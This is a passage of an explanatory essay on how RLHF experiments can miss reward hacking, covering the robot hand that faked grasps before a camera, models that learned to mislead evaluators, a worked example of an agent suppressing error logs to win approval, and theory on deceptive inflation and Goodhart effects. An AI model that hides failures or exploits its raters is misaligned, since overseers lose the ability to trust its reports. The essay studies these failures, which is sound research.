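# How alignment experiments can miss reward hacking and exploited human ratings

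## Ratings as training target and as measure of success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the system towards whatever the second model scores highly. Developers have used it to train simulated robots, text summarisers and most of the well-known chatbots. Its weakness is that behaviour can look good to the people judging it without being good. If the experimenter checks the result by asking similar people for similar judgements, the check will show an improvement that is not there.

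OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes an early example in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. Trained on human judgements, it instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were watching video, and Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was merely in front of it, and so gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. They knew what they wanted the robot to do but misjudged what it had done.

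OpenAI published an animation of the trick but did not say who noticed it or how. Because the scene was a simulation, the software held the exact positions of the hand and the object, and a second camera angle would presumably have been enough to show the gap between them. The researchers drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth, which was a sensible fix but required already knowing about the problem.

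### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the procedure behind that work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The procedure starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. A policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs, which here are movements.

The researchers first collected comparisons by showing a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Contractors did most of this work. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and spent three to five seconds on each pair on average. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

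The comparisons then go into fitting a reward model, whose job is to predict which output people will prefer. It gives a score to each moment of behaviour, adds up the scores over a clip, and turns the difference between two clips into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the total for clip A. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the model gives high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for slips of attention, but not for a mistake that all the raters make in the same direction, such as misjudging depth from a fixed camera, because a shared mistake leaves the same pattern in the data as a real preference.

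Once there is a reward model, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize predicted reward. While the policy trains, raters keep judging new clips of its behavior, and their answers are used to correct the reward model.

The last step is to check whether the training worked. For Atari games and standard robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues graded the policy using the score from the game or simulator, which they had hidden from it during training. New behaviours, such as a backflip, had no such score, so the researchers stated the goal in words, asked a person to judge how well the agent met it, and published videos. This kind of grading is fairly safe for a backflip, which OpenAI described as simple to judge but hard to specify, but a grasp seen from only one angle turned out to be harder to judge.

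The same steps apply to language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI had people compare pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used it to improve the policy that wrote the summaries.

### Three rewards and two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that discussions of "reward" in this setting conflate. True quality (R\*) is what the experimenter wants, such as a correct answer, established independently of the ratings under test. Human approval (R-human) is the verdict of human evaluators, who usually have limited time and information. Training reward (R-train) is the automatic score that training optimizes, usually the output of a reward model.

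Cost is the reason for having all three. Establishing true quality typically takes experts working without a time limit, often several per item. Individual evaluators with a few minutes each are cheaper, but according to Wen and colleagues, they are known to rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, wordy or sycophantic (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). Even these evaluators are too slow to score every output generated in training, so a reward model scores outputs in their place and inherits their failings.

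True quality also depends on what the experimenter wants. Players of the racing game Enduro normally score by passing other cars, but Christiano and colleagues trained one agent to drive level with the other cars. The game's score therefore did not measure how well that agent did its task.

If all three quantities are on one scale, the error in the training reward splits into two parts:

$$R_{train} - R^* = (R_{train} - R_{human}) + (R_{human} - R^*)$$

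Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true quality it stands for, and it can work through either bracket.

An experiment with the game of Pong shows that an agent can earn high training reward for behaviour that people would not approve of. Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. A program that knew the true score supplied the answers, so rater error played no part. The reward model still captured only some of the goal, and the resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points without ever scoring any, in volleys that repeated endlessly. Anyone watching would have seen that something was wrong. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, so that raters can mark the strange behaviour down.

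The robot hand won approval without grasping the ball. This is rating exploitation, a form of reward hacking that exploits the human evaluators themselves, so that their approval rises but quality does not. Collecting new comparisons does not fix the problem, because an evaluator who mistakes a hand in front of the ball for a grasp will keep preferring that clip, and each new comparison reinforces the same error in the reward model. Scott Emmons, a researcher who has worked on the theory of this problem, describes it more generally in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). He explains that RLHF optimises the reward that a person estimates from what they can observe, and he calls the person's overestimate "inflation".

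### Why inflated approval is hard to notice

A careful team might check a newly trained model in three ways and still miss the errors that the original raters missed, because all three checks rely on the same kind of human judgment. The team might test the reward model on comparisons it has never seen, as Christiano and colleagues did with a bit more than a third of their data. But those comparisons come from the same raters, so a reward model that has learned the raters' blind spot will predict them well. The team might also hire new evaluators to compare the model before and after training, but they watch the same video, or read the same answer under the same time limit, and miss what the original raters missed. Finally, a developer might look through a few dozen outputs by hand. Developers know more than contractors, which helps, but on a long proof or an unfamiliar medical question they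 are also in a hurry and judge by how an answer reads.

By contrast, any of those checks could have caught the fault in Pong. Wen and colleagues point out that when a model exploits only the training reward, people can still recognise and reject the bad outputs, but they lose this protection once they are misled as well. They also give a reason why the second case should be less common. Training acts on the reward model's score, not directly on the evaluators' verdicts, so a fault counts as rating exploitation only if it carries over from the reward model to real people. This can still happen, as it did in their own experiment, where evaluators approved wrong answers more often after RLHF.

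The alignment researcher John Wentworth draws a stronger conclusion in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers normally improve a product by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. He argues that RLHF undermines this process because it removes the faults people can see and selects for the places where they systematically overlook problems. He adds that the model need not be very capable for this to happen, since selection pressure is enough. A commenter beneath the essay objected that Wentworth treats the matter as all or nothing, when RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, in proportions that are still unknown. The objection seems right about the overall value of RLHF. But the measurement problem remains, because the commenter grants that RLHF hides some problems, and an experimenter cannot tell from a rise in approval whether problems were fixed or hidden.

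Sometimes the choice of what to measure already excludes a problem. The usual versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning excessive force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque does not show on video. This was reasonable because they wanted to test whether a policy could learn what raters are able to express. But a developer who cared about motor wear could not have used the ratings to train or test for it.

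The same experiments included a positive control, a run in which the effect should appear if the apparatus works. Alongside the human raters, the researchers ran training with the program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, which was possible only because the games have their own scores. On Qbert, training with the program's answers eventually came near the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, while training with human answers never got past the first level. The apparatus therefore worked, and the problem was probably the human judgements. The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing to evaluate. The comparison is only suggestive, because there was a single run with human raters.

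### The vocabulary of checking

A proxy is a quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. One example is ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. Wen and colleagues cite a model that earned high ROUGE scores with barely readable text. Overoptimisation means training a model so heavily on a proxy that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises.

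Goodhart's law is the general rule behind such cases: a measure becomes less accurate once people, or training algorithms, aim at it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before. Applied to RLHF, the law predicts that training on human approval will make approval a worse guide to quality, even if the same evaluators work just as hard.

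To find out whether that has happened, an experimenter needs gold labels, which are trusted answers to test items, obtained independently of the rater being checked. For a question about a long story, the gold label might be the answer that several readers agreed on with no time limit, which the experimenter then compares with the verdict of someone who had three minutes. With gold labels, the experimenter can compute two rates for the evaluators. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that they approve, so it is 80% if they accept 40 of 50 correct answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they approve, so it is 40% if they accept 20 of 50 wrong answers.

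Overall approval mixes these rates with the model's accuracy. Writing $q$ for the share of outputs that are correct, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{approval} = q\,s + (1 - q)\,f$$

Approval can therefore rise because $q$ rose, which is what everybody hopes, or because $f$ did. Invented figures for 100 answers show how alike the two can look:

| | Before training | After a real gain | After rating exploitation |
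|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Correct answers approved | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total approved | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 60% |

An experimenter who sees only the totals gets 60 and then 70 in both cases. Adding evaluators would make the estimate of 70 more precise, but it would not help the experimenter tell which column applies.

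Replacing human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs such as chatbot answers, doesn't help much. If the judge was trained on human preferences, it may well share the human weakness for long and confident answers. Agreement between the judge and human raters is then poor evidence that either is right. Misleading measures of success have practical consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, even though its test results had been favourable.

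### Confounds

Even an experimenter with gold labels can misread a result because of a confound, which is a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), Wentworth gives an example from his time as a data scientist at a startup. His team wanted more visitors to sign up, so they showed different versions of the pages to different visitors and counted clicks. Some changes appeared to matter, and the team took these as evidence of what information users cared about. Later, while investigating an oddity in the daily sign-ups, he found in the server logs that pages took seconds to load during busy periods, and this delay affected clicks far more than any page design did.

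The delay had also produced some of the team's biggest results. For example, swapping two screens could put an extra screen before the slow one and hide the wait, and the team had read the gain as a preference for one screen's content. Their statistics were also wrong, because they had treated visitors as independent when a slow server drove many of them away at once. Wentworth says in a footnote that he forgot the real percentages and made up the ones in his story. He vouches only that delay had by far the largest effect.

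Experimenters can also misread why ratings rose. Suppose a model's answers grow longer during training and approval goes up. The experimenter may credit better reasoning, but the evaluators, with three minutes each, may have run out of time to check the longer answers. Or a different group of evaluators may have rated the later answers.

Wentworth advises measuring many things at once, because the real cause may then be among them. He borrows a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about an experimenter whose rats kept finding the door where the food had been last time. The experimenter repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell. They were going by the sound of the floor, and they lost their way only when he set the corridor in sand. A reader commented under Wentworth's essay that measuring more variables also raises the odds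 that some will correlate by chance. That is a real problem for a study with a few hundred ratings, and a reason to choose the main comparison before collecting them. Researchers can then use the extra measurements, such as answer length or the time each evaluator spent, to test rival explanations of the result.

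## What ratings alone can reveal in theory

Suppose evaluators approve 57.5% of a model's answers before training and 65% afterwards. By the identity introduced earlier, the approval rate $a$ depends on the share of correct answers (now written $c$), the evaluators' sensitivity $s$ and their false positive rate $f$:

$$a = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct before training, and raters approve 70% of the correct answers (the sensitivity) and 45% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). They then approve 0.35 + 0.225, or 57.5%, of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing but no less common, and the false positive rate rises to 60%, approval rises to 0.35 + 0.30, or 65%.

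### One number and three unknowns

The developer sees only the 65% approval rate, which gives one equation for three unknowns. A real improvement could also produce this rate. If 80% of the answers are now correct and the evaluators are as careful as before, approval is 0.56 + 0.09, again 65%. Approval would also be 65% if training had mixed effects, raising the share of correct answers to 60% and the false positive rate to 57.5%.

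Having several evaluators rate the same answer adds some information, because it shows how often they agree. Suppose their mistakes are independent, meaning that one evaluator's error on an answer makes another's no more likely. Two evaluators would then both approve 42.5% of answers if nothing had improved, and 43.25% if 80% were now correct. A developer would need around 17,000 answers to detect that difference with any confidence. With three evaluators per answer, the developer could in principle solve for all three unknowns from the pattern of votes, as long as evaluators approve correct answers more often than wrong ones.

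Rating exploitation breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong answers in every 100 are persuasive, and each evaluator approves them 70% of the time, just as with correct answers. The other 20 are clumsy, and each evaluator approves them 45% of the time. The average false positive rate is still 60%, as before. But no pattern of votes separates the 30 persuasive answers from the 50 correct ones, however many people rate each answer. The votes look the same as they would for a model with 80 correct answers. A developer who ran the three-evaluator calculation on these votes would get a precise estimate of 80% correct, when the true figure is 50%.

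### Correcting the approval rate

A developer who knows the two error rates can rearrange the identity to find the share correct:

$$c = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The correction works for LLM judges as well as human ones, because the formula doesn't depend on who gives the approval.

With the old false positive rate of 45%, the formula turns 65% approval into 0.20/0.25, or 80% correct. This is worse than no correction, because it turns a 7.5-point rise in approval into an apparent 30-point rise in correctness. With the false positive rate remeasured on the new model's answers, the formula gives 0.05/0.10, or the true 50%. The correction therefore needs error rates that apply to the answers being tested.

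A second difficulty is that small errors in the fresh measurements can cause large errors in the estimate. The formula divides by $s - f$, which is close to zero when evaluators approve wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones. If the new false positive rate had been 62% in the developer's sample instead of 60%, the estimate would have dropped from 50% correct to 37.5%. When $s$ equals $f$, the formula divides by zero and the ratings carry no information about correctness.

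For independent samples, the standard error of the estimate (roughly how far sampling luck typically throws it off) is

$$\mathrm{SE}(c) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + (1-c)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}}{s - f}$$

The alternative is to ignore the ratings and have experts determine which answers are correct in a random sample from the new model. The table compares the methods for a developer with 1,000 ratings and 200 gold labels, when half the answers are correct. The correction uses the gold labels to measure the evaluators' error rates on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

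| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Standard error with the correction | Standard error with gold labels alone | Standard error with both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 70% | 45% | 15 points | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 70% | 60% | 37 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

The correction beats direct labelling only when the evaluators are very good. In the last row it is useless, and the developer would do far better to count the correct answers in the gold sample. Measuring the new false positive rate also already requires gold labels for the new model's answers. If those answers are a random sample, the developer can use the labels to estimate the share correct without any correction.

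The last column uses prediction-powered inference. The developer first averages the ratings over a large set of answers, then uses a smaller random sample with both ratings and gold labels to estimate how much the ratings overshoot, and subtracts that amount. In the running example, approval is 65% and the overshoot is 15 points, which gives 50%. The refined version used in the table also gives the ratings less weight when they track the gold labels poorly. Unlike the correction, this method never divides by $s - f$, so poor raters do not bias it, although they contribute very little. With the error rates in the last row, even an unlimited supply of nearly free ratings from an LLM judge would reduce the number of gold labels needed by only about 1%.

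### Problems that developers stop seeing

Wentworth's objection to RLHF starts from the fact that developers use results like these to decide what to fix. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he expects trouble to begin when an organisation notices some problems in advance and tries to train them away instead of dealing with their causes. It ends up with problems that are no longer easy to notice, which in terms of the identity means that it tried to raise $c$ but raised $f$.

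Wentworth considers the objection that this argument proves too much, since organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that the problems often come out only after a disaster, and that 20th-century organisations lacked the means to kill everyone. One reader countered that competition and the law usually put a badly run organisation out of business well before then. That is often true, but customers and courts act on harm that somebody has noticed. They offer some protection against a chatbot that gives bad directions, but much less against one that gives plausible advice whose harm appears years later.

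One commenter objected that RLHF fixes some problems as well as hiding others. Wentworth replied that companies will fix easily noticed problems whether or not alignment researchers work on RLHF, because customers will complain, engineers will file bugs, and companies will train the problems out of their models. The commenter thought that for problems of intermediate difficulty, early research on RLHF would reveal failures in time to develop better techniques. Wentworth accepted that he was assuming such cases to be rare, and neither of them had data on how rare they are.

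### Scoring human ratings with human ratings

The discussion under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters, returned to whether experiments could settle such questions. In the dialogue, Simplicia is hopeful about current training methods, while Doomimir expects powerful AI to kill everyone. Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes about what looks good, and that training will favour a system that models the rating process over one that adopts its designers' intended goals. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but wants evidence from real systems.

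The argument continued in the comments, where participants wrote as the two characters. Simplicia cited OpenAI's summarisation study, which seemed to have caught a model exploiting its reward, since people liked the summaries less once training had gone too far. A commenter writing as a "Wentworth-flavored" Doomimir replied that the study still used human ratings to decide which summaries were good, so it could not detect cases where the ratings themselves were wrong in ways that nobody noticed.

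The study compared the training reward with human approval, so it could detect a policy that scored well on the reward model but that people disliked. It had no independent measure of quality, so a misleading summary that both the reward model and the raters scored highly would have counted as a success. Simplicia was right that experimenters can observe the first kind of reward hacking, but the reply concerned the second kind, which this study could not detect.

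The commenter then argued that a result can show that the process of finding and fixing faults has already broken down only if the evaluation rests on something better than the labels used for training. The commenter cited OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model supplies the training labels and the researchers keep more reliable labels to check the result. The commenter praised that design but warned against taking the headline analysis at face value.

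Human raters can still serve as a check on other human raters, as long as the second group can tell apart answers that looked alike to the first. For example, a second group can catch the first group's mistakes if it has the source document, an hour instead of three minutes, or training in the subject.

Better labels would catch only some of the failures the commenter considered likely. Raters tend to reward answers with detailed citations, and neither they nor the developers have time to check them, so a model may learn to invent citations. Anyone who takes the time to look them up can catch this. A model may also learn to repeat a falsehood that most people believe. An expert could supply the gold label, but if experts believe the falsehood too, their labels will be wrong in the same way as the ratings. The commenter also imagined recommendations that work well at first but do great damage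 later, which no label available during training would help to catch.

### Random noise and shared mistakes

Simplicia also points to experiments showing that neural networks can learn well from badly labelled data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network still performs well when researchers add twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong label. She asks why biased ratings should then cause more than a small loss of performance.

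The MNIST result is possible because the correct label gives the right digit a small lead. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits come to about two per digit, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about three out of 21. A network that learns the most common label therefore learns the right one, and more data makes the lead easier to detect.

The condition in Simplicia's statement fails when raters share a mistake. Suppose that 60% of people who see the robot hand in front of the ball take it for a grasp. The most common label is then wrong, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from 60% with one rater to about 98% with 101. One commenter made a related point by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky argues that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so the best predictor of their ratings has to include the errors.

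A network that copied the raters' mistake on a few unusual clips would lose only a little accuracy as a classifier. The mistake does more harm when a policy is trained to maximise those ratings, because training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are of a type that fools raters into giving top marks. A single random sample will be such an answer 1% of the time, but the best-rated of 100 samples will be one 63% of the time, if these answers always get higher ratings than the others. The MNIST experiments involve no such selection, because the network doesn't influence which digits it sees.

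Simplicia's better defence is that developers restrict how far training can move the model. They usually add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. She argues that spontaneous threats or bribes to raters would require a big move, whereas ordinary sycophancy would be a smaller and less frightening problem. The mathematics supports her point about bribes. If the original model produced some type of answer once in a million times, a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of at least $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8, compared with a minimum of about 4.6 for a type the original model produced once in a hundred times.

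So the penalty works best against behaviour that would look strange to anyone and worst against mistakes the original model already made fairly often, which are also the mistakes raters are most likely to overlook. The commenter writing as Doomimir made a related point about bribery, that tricking people into doing something is much easier than threatening or bribing them when you have no means of paying. On this view, the absence of blackmail from chatbots is weak evidence about whether they have picked up subtler ways of winning approval.

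Simplicia and her opponent also disagree about whether language models learn these tricks at all. She points out that the robot learned its behaviour from scratch by trial and error, while language models get most of their abilities from predicting text and are only lightly adjusted using ratings. Her opponent replies that a model trained on internet text has more information about human error, and adds that people who work with RLHF report more exploitation of raters as models grow. Simplicia asks for details of those reports and gets none. The arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that ratings would not reveal the exploitation but not how much of it there is.

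### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and co-authors proved a theorem about tricks like the robot hand's in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that evaluators see only part of what the system did and reason sensibly about the rest. An evaluator forms a belief about the unseen part, then estimates how good the whole run was by averaging over the possibilities according to that belief. When comparing two runs, the evaluator tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate, following the same logistic rule that reward models use. The paper also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, so the result cannot be due to too little data or weak training.

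Under these conditions training maximises how good the behaviour appears, averaged over everything the policy does. Call this average $J_{obs}$, and call the true average value $J$. The gap between them has two parts. $E^+$ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the behaviour, counting the runs that they don't overestimate as zero, and $E^-$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

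$$J_{obs} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The trained policy appears at least as good as the truly best policy, because training maximised how good it appears. If it is in fact worse, the equation implies that evaluators overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and co-authors call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their theorem states that at least one of the two occurs whenever RLHF under these conditions fails to find a truly best policy.

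A software agent can also commit deceptive inflation, as the robot hand did. Suppose an agent can try to install a program. Success earns 6 points, while failure breaks other software and loses 8. The two are equally likely, so trying is worth −1 on average, and the agent should do nothing, which is worth 0. The evaluator sees only a log. If error messages appear in the log, the evaluator scores both outcomes correctly. But if the agent suppresses the messages, a failure leaves a blank log, and the evaluator assumes that nothing happened and gives it 0. Trying then appears to be worth 3 points on average, more than doing nothing. Training on these scores will teach the agent to attempt the installation and hide any errors, although the true average is still −1.

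Overjustification means spending effort on reassuring the evaluator. Suppose another installation always works and is worth 5 points, but its log is short, and an evaluator who is only 60% sure that it worked rates it 3. If the agent instead prints pages of detail, the evaluator becomes certain that it worked, but the wasted time lowers the installation's value to 4. The evaluator rates this version 4, so training favors it over the better version rated 3. The evaluator's view of the agent has become more accurate, but the user is worse off, and an experimenter who looked only for false approvals would miss the loss.

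The theorem does not show that RLHF always fails, since the policy that looks best may also be the best one if the evaluators can see enough. The result is stronger than it might seem because it assumes sensible evaluators, so a limited view is enough to cause trouble even without carelessness or bias. Real raters are also careless and biased, and their mistakes in reasoning add to the problem.

Lang and co-authors also studied whether researchers could recover the true values from evaluators' choices. This is sometimes possible if the researchers know how evaluators form beliefs from what they see. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help. The later paper by Lang and Forré extends this idea to cases where researchers know the evaluators' beliefs less precisely. Both approaches need information that the ratings don't contain,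 just as the correction for approval needs a false positive rate from another source.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

A second line of theory, from economics, concerns what an evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that a trained AI agent will neglect any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The equilibrium in the title is a division of effort that the agent would gain nothing by changing.

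The argument starts from four assumptions. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless. The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions, and each dimension improves with effort at a diminishing rate.

Wang and Huang then describe how the agent weighs each dimension. If the designer gives dimension $i$ a weight $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it with weight $r_i$, the agent behaves as if its own weight were

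$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Relative to the designer's weights, the agent's weights are lowest for the dimensions that nobody evaluates. The agent therefore puts less effort into them, and the designer gets less total value than the same effort could have produced.

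For example, suppose the designer gives accuracy and clarity a weight of 1 each, while the evaluators reward only clarity, also with a weight of 1. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let the quality of each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent's weights are then 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. With 100 units of effort, it spends 80 on clarity and 20 on accuracy, whereas the designer would have wanted 50 on each. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5%.

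The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal agent, not with the model before training. If the untrained model could put only 60 units of effort into the task, it would reach 11.0 even if it divided them perfectly between the two dimensions. Training would then have made the model better overall while skewing its effort towards clarity. The theorem is therefore compatible with RLHF doing a lot of good, and "reward hacking" in the theorem covers more than a rise in reward with no rise in true quality.

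The claim that this follows from finite evaluation alone also seems too strong. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall judge could score everything at once, and answer that a single score gives the agent feedback on only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge. But in their model the designer's goal is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort ideally. The agent neglects a dimension because the score doesn't respond to it, which the formula for the agent's weights assumes. That assumption is reasonable for human ratings, since raters can't reward what they can't see, but it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

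The second result in the paper concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some share of the pairs of tools, because the output of one tool can be the wrong input for the next. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that adds five checks for each new tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but 10% with 100. To keep coverage from falling, the team's spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools.

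This part of the argument is persuasive as a warning about cost. But the paper also concludes that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, and the model doesn't support that. In the example above, the evaluators measured one dimension out of two and the loss was 5%. If they measure one out of 100, with the same weights, the loss is about half a percent. When they measure almost nothing, the evaluation influences little of the agent's effort, and the rest goes where the designer would want it. This result depends on the agent caring about unmeasured dimensions in the right proportions, which nobody should count on, but it does show that low coverage doesn't necessarily mean severe reward hacking.

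Wang and Huang also propose an index, $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, for predicting before release where a model will go wrong. A developer can probe the reward model to find out how strongly it rewards a pleasing tone, but must also know how much a pleasing tone should really count compared with accuracy. If the developer estimates that by asking the same kind of rater, the raters' bias will be in both the numerator and the denominator, and the index will look normal.

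So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, but the paper ends with a conjecture about agents that make the evaluation less accurate by producing work that is harder to assess. Wang and Huang suggest that this becomes worthwhile for the agent above some level of capability, and that beyond that level a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off. They call the situation below that level the Goodhart regime and the one above it the Campbell regime, after the scholars who described similar effects in social science. The Campbell regime is closer to rating exploitation, because the agent in effect raises the false positive rate. Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not proved the conjecture, because the argument needs a stronger assumption and one step of the proof is incomplete.

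### Missing signals and unused signals

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines two ways an evaluation can be blind to a failure. In both, the evaluation's measurements look normal while the system is failing, and no other signal raises an alarm. The blindness is structural if no calculation on the available signals could distinguish the failure from normal operation. It is incidental if some measurement could have done so but nobody had put it in place. Bajaj's examples of incidental blindness include a filter for personal data that nobody switched on.

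Whether a blind spot is structural or incidental depends on which signals count as available. The 30 persuasive wrong answers are a structural blind spot if a developer has only the evaluators' votes, because the votes don't show that those answers are wrong, but an incidental one if the developer can pay experts to check a sample. Likewise, the robot hand's trick was a structural blind spot for anyone with only the single camera view, but an incidental one for anyone with access to the simulator.

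Bajaj's main example from training shows that this distinction can be hard to draw. TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning, had a one-line error that replaced a separate value for each word fragment with an average over the whole text. Training runs looked healthy, with the loss falling and the scores improving, although the calculations behind them were wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj classes it as structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed it. But anyone could have read the code and the specification, and a test on a small input with a known answer might also have caught the error, so it was incidental if "available" evidence includes these checks.

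Bajaj also classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent failures. That figure is hard to interpret because a failure becomes a public incident only after somebody notices it, so the count leaves out failures that have stayed silent.

Wentworth's essay has cases of both kinds. He imagines a future AI that designs a cheap fusion generator, which works as advertised but can be turned into a bomb by anyone. The AI could have told its user this, but the user never asked. The harm from leaded petrol was harder to detect, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large population to show it. The hardest case is a medieval lord who watches a technician make gunpowder while two advisers disagree about what the powder does. The lord knows too little to judge between their arguments, and the only experiment he can run is to mix the powder himself.

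## Training experiments scored by a second rater

Researchers often look for reward hacking by training a policy to maximize one score and then grading its outputs with a second rater not used in training, such as a group of people, a larger reward model or an LLM judge. They train several copies of the policy under different amounts of optimization pressure, or save one copy at several stages, and plot both scores against the amount of training. If the training reward keeps rising while the second rater's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting a fault in the training reward.

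### Summaries that people stopped liking

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that Simplicia cited, reports an early version of this experiment. The policy summarised posts from the website Reddit, and RLHF worked well with ordinary settings. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model with ten times as many parameters that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

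The researchers then deliberately overtrained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model. They used a weaker KL penalty for each successive policy, so that each moved further from the starting model. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones the labellers liked least.

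When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, quality peaked earlier and lower than when they used the reward models to choose. ROUGE also matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% for the policy trained on human feedback. Some of that drop probably came from harder comparisons, since labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70% to about 60%.

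### A formula for overoptimisation

A curve like this needs many human judgements, because each point is an average over noisy comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by replacing the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They call it the gold reward model, but unlike the gold labels described earlier, its scores are correct only because the experiment defines them to be. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy for high proxy scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

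Gao and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, they measured distance from the starting model using KL divergence.

For best-of-n sampling, KL divergence has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of all possible answers that a given answer beats on the proxy score. A random answer is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for them,

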